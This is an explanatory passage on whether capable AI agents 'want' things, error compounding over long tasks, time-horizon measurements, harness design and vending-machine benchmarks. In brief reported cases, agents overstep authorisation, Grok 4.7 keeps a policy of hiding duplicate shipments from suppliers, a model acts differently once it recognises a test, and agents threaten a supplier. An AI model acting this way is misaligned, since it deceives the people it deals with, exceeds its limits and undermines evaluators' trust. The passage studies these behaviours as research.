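Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, defended Soares by taking the definition literally. He argued that a language model with the right training, the right prompt and a harness that runs it in a loop keeps pursuing things despite obstacles, so it wants them. He added that wanting is a matter of degree and that future systems will have more of it. He agreed that a model would be very safe if its prompt determined what it wanted and people could see its goals by reading its reasoning, but said "it would still count as wanting things". He pointed out that Soares's title refers to wanting in general, not specifically to hidden or uncontrollable wanting.

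Christiano accepted this as a possible definition, but thought it made the argument an equivocation. If every system that completes a long task wants to complete it by definition, we can't conclude that it will resist its users. That depends on whether they can change what it wants. An agent that wants to do whatever it was last prompted to do will readily help close the shop it had been helping to run.

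By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed little about how models behaved. Christiano suggested that it would be clearer to say that agents already want things, and that they will become more worrying as they grow more competent if their wants ever conflict with ours. Kokotajlo replied that this was almost exactly what he usually told people. Both accepted that models in a harness could pursue the goals they were given. They still disagreed about whether getting better at long tasks also makes a goal harder to replace, which the behavioural definition does not settle.

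Alex Turner, a researcher who has often criticised Soares's side of the debate, wanted predictions. He expected AI to manage tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness", meaning a goal the system carries from one situation to the next. He also expected most of an agent's apparent drive to come from the harness, which would repeatedly prompt the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and review the result.

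Turner made a forecast based on part of this argument. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that beat a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookstore at least half the time, as judged by readers who didn't know which was which or by models that usually agreed with such readers. If that happened, he was 85% confident that models "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together these give about a 60% chance that a tool-like model could write such novels by that date.

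Turner admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. One reader replied that this was nearly the whole disagreement, and that the difference between a tool and an agent might be as hard to state as the difference between living and non-living matter once was. Turner proposed that people judge the bet without a theory, perhaps by polling researchers on how much a given system seemed to want things, and leave unclear cases undecided. He also wondered what observation had convinced Soares that GPT-4 did *not* want things, since it could presumably serve as a test.

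But a novel is an odd choice for this test. Nothing happens in a novel unless the author writes it, so a model can plan the whole plot and meet few outside obstacles. Even a clear win for the model would be little evidence against Soares's argument about unpredictable tasks. A year in the shop is a better test because suppliers and customers do things the model can't control.

### Model and harness as bearers of the goal

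Much of the dispute depends on what we count as the system. In one reader's example, a calculator has no preferences about anything outside its own calculations. If someone builds it into a machine that steers a ship to Lisbon, the whole machine keeps heading for Lisbon, but the calculator hasn't changed. The reader would call the calculator a tool and the whole machine something more.

The same division works for a language model and a harness that reminds it of the goal every morning. In principle, the model could be indifferent to next month's profits and only produce a good reply to this morning's text. The whole system would still recover from late deliveries and pursue profit for a year, so by Soares's definition the whole system wants profit. (How well a harness can do this is a practical matter of memory, notes and checks.)

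Greenblatt compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term. For example, an AI could work on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to advance the project. The AI might learn to want a good rating for the hour, and nobody would have trained it to care how the project ends. Greenblatt conceded that this AI might do worse than one trained on final results, because some good actions look pointless after an hour. But training on final results is slow and expensive when projects are this long.

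Companies seem to work in a similar way, since one can pursue a strategy for decades while most of its employees think about this week. Someone objected that companies involve plenty of wanting, because employees want to please their managers, who want to please theirs. Greenblatt agreed, but doubted that the wanting had to reach far into the future. But most companies that keep to a strategy have at least a few people who care about it and correct the others. If those people all left, the written strategy alone might not keep the company on course for long.

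If the goal is written in the prompt, the owner can change it there, but editing the prompt may not remove a lasting tendency that training has produced in the model. Greenblatt had the first case in mind when he argued that the agents of 2023 carried little risk of hidden goals, because people had written the prompts and the harness themselves and could read the model's reasoning. He added that this might stop being true if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for results and leave it to work out how to get them.

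It also matters for the necessity claim. A model that stays on a goal only because of its harness is a counterexample if the model by itself counts as generally intelligent, but not if only the model and harness together do, because the combined system has goal coherence. Another reader pointed out that behavioural wanting depends on how an AI is connected to the world, so the same reasoning might count as wanting in one arrangement and not in another. That makes behavioural wanting a poor guide to what intelligence consists of.

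### Intelligence without long-term pursuit

Some researchers have proposed advanced AI designed not to pursue long-term goals. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described one such model, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Under this model, society would get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each of which would do a bounded task with limited time and resources and then stop. One might design a chip, another translate a contract, and others develop new services, so that the collection could take on practically any kind of work. The collection would be generally intelligent, though no service in it would need a goal that extended beyond its task.

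For the shop, one service would forecast demand, another would compare wholesalers and a third would suggest prices. The owner would choose among their proposals. The year-long goal would belong to the owner and to the arrangement of services, as in Greenblatt's example of the employee and the manager.

The main objection is that somebody has to coordinate the services, and on a long project coordination may be most of the work. People are slow, so an owner who gives this job to an AI will often outcompete one who doesn't. The coordinator would then be an agent with a year-long goal, even if every service under it were bounded. Drexler can reply that planning can also be a service, one that proposes plans and lets people decide. This works as long as people are willing to accept the delay. But the objection is about what competition will lead people to build, so it doesn't refute Drexler's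 point that broad ability and long-term goals can exist separately.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues proposed a different design, called Scientist AI, that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories that account for the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. If asked whether a new drug is safe, the system would give a probability based on all the theories that fit the evidence, and it would have no stake in the answer. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that it could estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

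Scientist AI is close to a system that answers any question and then stops. The main objection is that anyone could build an agent around it with a simple loop. Its designers could limit who can use it and which questions it may answer, but those limits would restrict its use without showing that the design itself prevents long-term pursuit.

Besides explaining data, scientific research requires someone to choose experiments, as Soares's biologist does, and to keep choosing them with the same problem in mind. A Scientist AI could identify which experiment would be most informative, and people could decide whether to run it. The people, not the AI, would then have the long-term goal. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI that can explain and predict as well as the best scientists in every field. If somebody did, many people would call it generally intelligent, and it would be a strong counterexample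 to the necessity claim.

### Agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, both sides were arguing about agents that could barely finish an afternoon's work. Since then, agents have run simulated and real shops, and they can try another method when the first one fails. In the behavioural sense, they want things more than GPT-4 did. Soares expected ability at long tasks and this kind of wanting to increase together, and they have. But his definition seems to almost guarantee that they would, so the result is weak evidence for anything beyond the definition.

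The same agents also fit much of what Turner and Christiano expected. A model that runs a shop under one prompt will repair software or plan a holiday under another, usually without trying to return to running the shop. Its main goal comes from the prompt each time, and the harness often repeats that goal during the task. If long tasks required a model to keep one goal across all contexts, agents this adaptable should have been much worse at them.

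Current AI agents are less clearly "tool-like" in Turner's sense. Developers now rely far more on reinforcement learning, including on tasks with many steps, and Greenblatt expected his reassurance to weaken if this happened. Some agents have also gone beyond what their users or developers authorised while pursuing a task. This shows that agents can be persistent in getting past obstacles, but the behaviour may come from pursuing the assigned goal too hard as easily as from a goal of the agent's own.

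*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable independent work. It introduces simple tests of these abilities and compares the results with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95, and three other tests correlated with it above 0.8. The results are preliminary, and since newer models tend to be better at almost everything, two unrelated tests might also show a high correlation. The results fit Soares's view that adjusting to surprises matters a great deal, but they don't favour his view of wanting over Christiano's, because a model can adjust well in pursuit of any goal.

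A better test would apply Christiano's change of goal to a task that lasts for months. An agent would run the shop for profit until June, when the owner would tell it to give the remaining stock away. If it switched completely, months of pursuing profit would have left it with no attachment to that goal. If it kept looking for reasons to charge, and agents with longer time horizons did so more than others, Soares's position would gain support. Researchers have measured related failures, such as goal drift, but mostly on much shorter tasks. Nobody yet knows whether a model that cares only about its next reply could, with a good enough harness, complete the hardest projects people do, such as several years of original research.

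## How small errors add up over a long task

An agent that wants to finish a long task can still fail because of small errors. If every step carries a small risk of a mistake, and one mistake is enough to spoil the result, long tasks will fail more often than short ones because they have more steps. On this explanation, an agent that lasts a year in the shop outlasts one that lasts a week because it makes fewer mistakes per step or repairs more of them, not because it has a special ability to stay coherent.

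### Steps that all have to go right

If an agent has a step accuracy of p, meaning it gets each step right with probability p, then its chance of getting all t steps of a task right is p^t. This assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, that a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, and that the agent never corrects its mistakes. With a step accuracy of 99%, the agent completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

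To find how many steps the agent completes at a chosen success rate s, we set p^t equal to s and take logarithms. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so t = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this makes progress easy to underestimate. An improvement in step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single questions, yet it adds more than 600 steps to the longest task that the agent completes half the time. Step accuracy could rise towards 100% by smaller and smaller amounts while the horizon kept doubling, as METR's measured time horizons have.

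Repairing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but catches and corrects 90% of those mistakes before they do any damage, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting mistake. Its effective step accuracy is 99.9%, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, although it is no better at any single step. In the shop, counting the cans in the machine before each order might achieve something like this. (Real checks take steps of their own, and those can go wrong too.)

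### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has used the same formula to argue that language models have no long-term future. Most of these models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and choose each one based on the text so far. A slide from one of his 2023 talks is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argued that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of staying inside it shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

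If e is the chance of a fatal error per token, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that even with a 0.1% error rate, the chance of a correct answer falls to half after about 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text. But language models often write correct programs much longer than a page, so either the error rate is tiny or the argument has a false assumption.

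LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Miranda lists two more: that the error rate is the same at every position, and that the model never recovers from an error. The argument is weakest on the last assumption. A participant in the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* pointed out that a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer and then correct it. When that happens, the chance of a wrong final answer rises and then falls, rather than rising with every token.

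Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model in which an agent is either on or off track and can move between the two. Suppose an agent on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and an agent off track has a 20% chance of getting back. The share of time it spends on track settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, and doesn't fall further as the task gets longer. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be about 1 in 23,000. Miranda proposes testing which model better describes systems that work with a reliable checker, such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs, but reports no results.

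Some mistakes can't be repaired. If the agent in the shop sends all its money to a fraudulent supplier, discovering the fraud doesn't bring the money back. The formula still applies to such mistakes if e is the rate of mistakes that nobody repairs. That rate depends on how good the model is at noticing its errors, what tools it has and how much error the task tolerates. It isn't determined by writing one token at a time. LeCun's argument therefore shows that unrepaired errors are ruinous over long tasks, for people as well as models, but it doesn't show that language models must leave many errors unrepaired.

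Another participant in the forum discussion defended a weaker version of the argument. A model trained to imitate human text may have few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and the longer it writes, the further it may get from anything in its training data. On this view, models should recover best from the kinds of mistakes people make and correct in public. Small grammatical errors appear all over the internet with correct text after them, so a model should be able to write grammatically forever. Scientific papers leave out the false starts that preceded them, so they should be harder for a model to write. When Fridman asked whether mostly truthful training data would pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun made the related point that training covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model could receive.

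The same participant tested GPT-4 at chess. It played sensible, legal moves well into the game and then lost track of the position. When asked for three legal replies to a check, it gave three illegal ones and chose to capture with a rook it no longer had. But developers can also train models on the results of their own attempts, which gives the models practice at recovering from mistakes. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

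### A running sum

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, and Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple adding task. On each turn, the model receives a common five-letter word, looks up its value in a dictionary that stays in the context window, and adds that value, a whole number between −99 and 99, to a running total. The dictionary provides all the knowledge the model needs and the words provide the plan, so the model only has to carry out the steps. In the first experiment, the models had to give each total without writing out any reasoning.

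All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Even so, the chance that the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, a model with a constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would reach that point in 15 turns, and a model that stayed at 99% would take 69. Qwen3-32B started close to 100%, so it must have become less accurate as it went on, and the results for individual turns confirm this.

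There were two likely causes. The text that the model had to read grew with every turn, and it also contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. If a model was less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, the cause was the length of the text. If accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, the mistakes were also a cause, because the number of turns had not changed.

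Accuracy fell both because the task grew longer and because the history contained earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the way language models learn, largely by predicting how a text will continue. After a long list of wrong totals, the most likely continuation is another wrong total. Length alone had almost no effect on very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they still became less accurate as the history filled with errors. For models like these, mistakes are not independent, and long tasks are harder than p^t predicts from accuracy on the first step.

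Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason first were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training on results may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The models also had no access to their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their old answers, so they handled each turn mostly independently.

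Other remedies helped less. Hiding all but the most recent turns made models last longer, but this works only because each new total depends on nothing older than the previous one. When asked to recheck their totals on every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first, but then filled their context windows sooner and got worse. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Telling a model to check its work may therefore not be enough to make it catch 90% of its errors.

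In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed on lists of more than about six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. If the formula holds, GPT-5's result implies a step accuracy of about 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made GPT-5's horizon five times as long. This is a problem for the diagnostic claim, at least on tasks like this one, because few people would say that GPT-5 was five times as intelligent, and a basic calculator could add up far longer lists than either model.

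Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in three tests more realistic than sums, using other researchers' notes on failed runs. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages depend on judgement, since an agent may repeat itself for other reasons, such as failing to find a better approach.

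Even if step accuracy isn't constant, p^t is often a fair approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs covering 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, the results best fit a geometric decline, in which each added step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. In the other eight, success follows a threshold. Strong models, for example, stay almost perfect up to a certain length and then fail abruptly, which a constant error rate cannot produce. The type of task affects how steep the decline is almost as much as the choice of model does.

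### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's measurements in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using minutes of human working time in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive material, equal to its 50% time horizon. Its chance of success would halve each time the task got longer by that amount. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

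The model applies however a task is divided into steps, equal or not, as long as the chance of success depends only on the total time. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon for every agent, however good it is. (The two columns of steps in the table above have the same ratio.) The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of a working week would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour.

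Ord tested the prediction on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR had measured 15, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise in the data. Across the models in METR's paper, 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as 50% horizons, compared with the predicted ratio of about one-third. Some later models are even further from the prediction.

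| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1 h 10 min | 11 h 59 min | 0.10 |
| Any agent with a constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 are METR's first estimates. If Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half. Instead, it could complete some tasks several hours long but failed surprisingly often on 30-minute tasks.

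Part of the gap comes from the measurements. In a note on its statistical choices, METR explains that a few failures on easy tasks flatten its whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Errors in the human completion times also lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. A rough correction for these errors gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The resulting ratio of 0.17 is still only about half of what Ord's model predicts.

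### Tasks of mixed difficulty

The ratio can also fall below 0.32 if some tasks are harder per minute than others, even when the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose an agent faces two equally common types of task, with a half-life of 1 hour on the harder type and 16 hours on the easier type. Its chance of success on tasks of t hours is then the average of 2^(−t) and 2^(−t/16).

This average reaches 80% at about 40 minutes, where the agent succeeds on 63% of the harder tasks and 97% of the easier ones. It reaches 50% at about 3 hours, where the agent succeeds on 12% and 88%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.22. On short tasks, the harder type causes nearly all the failures, which lowers the 80% horizon. By three hours, the agent is failing most of the harder tasks anyway, and the easier type keeps the average up. A wider mixture lowers the ratio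 further. With three equally common types and half-lives of 15 minutes, 4 hours and 64 hours, the 80% horizon is 17 minutes and the 50% horizon is about 3 hours 35 minutes. The ratio is then 0.08, slightly lower than the figure for Opus 4.5.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but he later changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted another researcher's analysis, which fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change. The curve is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the overall time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents, which implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, and 0.37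 for people. Ord had expected the estimate for Opus 4.5 to be closer to the human one because its two horizons were so far apart, and he admitted he was puzzled that it wasn't.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like these can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls over the course of a task. A falling rate would suggest that agents settle into a task, or that the hardest decisions tend to come early. But on the kind of curve METR uses, whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce exactly the same curve, and so would mixtures of tasks with rising failure rates.

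Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in two attempts as to complete an equally difficult two-hour task once. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding on both of two attempts should therefore be half the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding on one. It should be less than half if the failure rate falls during tasks, and more than half if the rate rises. Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, this finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. All the results also depend on assumptions that can't be tested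 with the data, such as that repeated attempts are independent.

A rising rate also has more than one possible explanation. Agents may get worse as they go on, or tasks that take people longer may be harder for machines minute by minute. Zhao argues that distinguishing between these explanations requires running the same task at several lengths, which Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum. Their models without thinking got worse as they went on, but adding numbers is a poor substitute for testing several hours of software engineering.

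People also fail less often on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes, which would be an important difference. He also pointed out that the data combined people of different ability, which has the same effect on the curve as mixing tasks.

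### Mistakes that the formula doesn't count

The formula counts each step as right or wrong, so someone has to decide which steps are right. In the running-sum task, the experimenters did this by supplying the plan, but an agent running the shop has to choose its own. If it signs a year's contract with an overpriced wholesaler on the first day, it can place every later order correctly and still go bankrupt. Counting the contract as one wrong step among thousands would treat it like a typing error, and the agent's record of careful ordering would not have predicted it.

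The number of steps also depends on the plan. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a 50-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time and a 200-step plan about 13%. An agent that finds the shorter route can therefore succeed more often than a more careful agent that doesn't. Mistakes can also share a cause. For example, one false belief about a delivery can spoil ten decisions in a row, even if the agent reasoned well about each one.

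Goal drift fits the formula least well. If an agent running a shop gradually starts to pursue friendly e-mails instead of profit, it may still issue each refund politely, promptly and for the correct amount. Every step is correct by its new standard, so its step accuracy looks excellent while the shop loses money.

Error correction can explain only so much, because an agent needs to know its goal to recognise some mistakes. A model can check a sum using only the rules of addition, but to recognise that a price cut in June was a mistake, an agent running a shop has to compare the result with the shop's purpose. If the agent has lost its original goal, it will compare the result with the wrong one and approve steps it should have caught.

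## How memory, notes and supporting software keep an agent on its task

An agent can check its work against its goal only while it can still read the goal. On a task longer than the context window, that depends on what the supporting software keeps in context, what the agent writes down and whether it rereads its notes.

### A task that outgrows the window

Suppose an owner asks an agent to run a shop for a year, make as much profit as possible and sell nothing that contains nuts. A harness can keep this instruction at the top of the context window all year, but the instruction leaves some questions open, such as whether the rule covers chocolate from a factory that also handles nuts. If the owner settles that question by e-mail in February, the answer becomes part of the ordinary history and can be lost with the rest of it.

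Over the next few weeks, orders, sales reports and e-mails fill the window. It still holds everything, but models get worse at finding and using what they need as the text grows. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this context rot in *LongHorizon-Harness* and warn that performance can drop sharply once the window fills past a certain point.

The harness then has to make room, either by dropping the oldest text or by having the model summarise it and keeping only the summary. If the harness drops the text, the agent has no sign that February's e-mail existed. If the model summarises it, the model must predict which details later work will need, and it can easily lose qualifications. It might shorten "The supplier promised 60 cans for Friday" to "60 cans restocked", and once the original e-mail has left the window, the agent may have nothing to check the summary against.

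Notes stored outside the context window last longer, but they help only if the agent writes down the right things and later looks them up. In Backlund and Petersson's vending machine experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, and never retrieved any of it, though the writing may still have helped it reason. The person who played the same game noted suppliers' e-mail addresses and account numbers, which a shopkeeper has to look up again.

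Finally, the harness may end the session and start a new instance of the same model with only the instruction and the notes in its window. The new instance has no record of which suppliers the previous one tried and rejected, or why, unless the notes include it. Ma and colleagues call this kind of failure task-state loss, meaning that the agent no longer has an accurate record of what the task requires, what it has done and what it has found out. A fresh start does keep the new instance from imitating old mistakes that aren't in its window. But if the notes describe a half-finished job as finished, the new instance has no reason to reopen it, and later decisions based on that error can lead the agent away from its original objective.

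### The same model in different harnesses

Ma and colleagues think most harnesses make this worse by having one agent do the work, track it and judge whether it is finished, all in the same growing text. Their harness divides these jobs among separate instances of a model. A manager sees the original task and a record of verified facts, but has no access to the computer. It chooses one subtask and states what would count as completing it. An executor does the subtask in a fresh window. An auditor then checks what happened by inspecting files, screens and logs, which it cannot change. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it, and the harness discards the executor's history before the next round. In the shop, the auditor would count the cans in the machine instead of relying on a report that somebody had restocked it.

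Ma and colleagues at Alibaba tested this loop with the company's model Qwen 3.7-Plus on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that combine desktop programs with typed commands. The model completed 51.8% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 80.7% when they put the loop around Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only typed commands, the score rose from 69.7% to 77.2%.

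These are success rates, not task lengths. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of human working time, the improvement on WeaveBench would mean that its time horizon had roughly tripled, because ln(0.518)/ln(0.807) is about 3.1. Chen and colleagues also report in their survey that models in general complete measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and that the harness often limits the length. Some of the gain in Ma and colleagues' tests may come from extra work, since each round uses three instances instead of one. A harness also can't supply every ability that a model lacks. Even with the loop, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed only 8.3% of the long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

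Results from WeaveBench's own makers, which Ma and colleagues reproduce, show how much the choice of harness can affect a comparison between models.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

In Anthropic's harness, Anthropic's model completes nearly three times as many tasks as OpenAI's, and in OpenAI's harness the order reverses. Each company presumably trains its models to work with its own tools, so a low score may show that a model is using unfamiliar tools rather than that it has lost its goal. Either way, nobody could read from these scores which model is better at long tasks without first choosing a harness. (The 80.7% doesn't belong in this table, because Ma and colleagues gave their agent full administrator rights and WeaveBench's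 makers did not.)

### Collapses in the simulated shop

Backlund and Petersson's original simulation had a simple harness and no auditor. They ran nine models five times each and measured final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, turning its initial $500 into an average of $2,218. The one human player reached $844 over 67 simulated days. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, while the person was still selling drinks at the end. A single human run can't show how much human results vary, though the player thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they played.

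Many of the collapses began when an agent tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived. The agent received an e-mail with an expected delivery date and told its helper program to restock on the morning of that date, but the goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably check again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet searched for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that it had closed the business. When the daily $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage only once, before the goods came, and then sent its supplier daily legal threats with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini started describing the tools it was about to use instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

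Whenever an agent stopped using its tools, the harness prompted it to continue its mission. This reminded the agents of their goal but didn't correct their false beliefs about the shop, such as whether a delivery had arrived. One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, corrected such a belief itself. It had declared the business a failure, but hundreds of messages later it reread an old e-mail, inferred from its date that the goods had arrived, and began selling them.

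Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents collapsed because their context windows had filled up. Sonnet's 30,000-token window was full after 51 days on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. This low correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and would not have filled its window until day 111. Without that model, the correlation in their data is about 0.8. Even so, full windows may not have caused the collapses, since an agent that sends many messages a day reaches every stage of a run on an earlier date.

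Memory loss could still explain a collapse that comes long after the context window fills, because an agent starts to lose old text only once the window is full. The transcripts are better evidence against memory loss, since they show agents misreading a delivery date they had been given, not searching for something they had forgotten. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse than agents with a smaller one. So a full window doesn't seem to explain the collapses, at least not by itself.

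### The shop in 2026

Vending-Bench 2, the current version, has better tools for notes and reminders. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The scores below are final bank balances, averaged over five or six runs, from Andon Labs' leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
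| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Andon Labs observes that the leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of the decline that affected every model in 2025. They also get good prices, either by bargaining or by finding better suppliers. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make $63,000. GPT-6 Astra still earns only about a quarter of that. If the best agents no longer stop working halfway through the year, most of this gap probably comes from weaker business skill, and the final balance measures goal coherence less well than it used to.

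*AutoVend* argues that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one example, Claude Fable 5.2, which finished twelfth. The model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, so its low balance was a sign of excessive caution rather than of losing track of its goal.

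Better notes also preserve bad decisions. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from its suppliers. An agent that rereads such a policy every week will be consistently dishonest, which still counts as coherent behavior over a long task.

### Real shops

In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a shop and customers could talk to it. The shop lost money in its first phase. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), Claude could research suppliers, handle requests and manage stock, but its mistakes added up and customers exploited its discounts. An agent that gives a discount to everyone who asks may still remember that it is supposed to make a profit. It fails to apply that goal when a customer wants something else, and a longer memory wouldn't necessarily help.

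The shop did better in the second phase, but between phases it had received a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and agents in new roles. These changes came all at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether the improvement came from the model or the harness.

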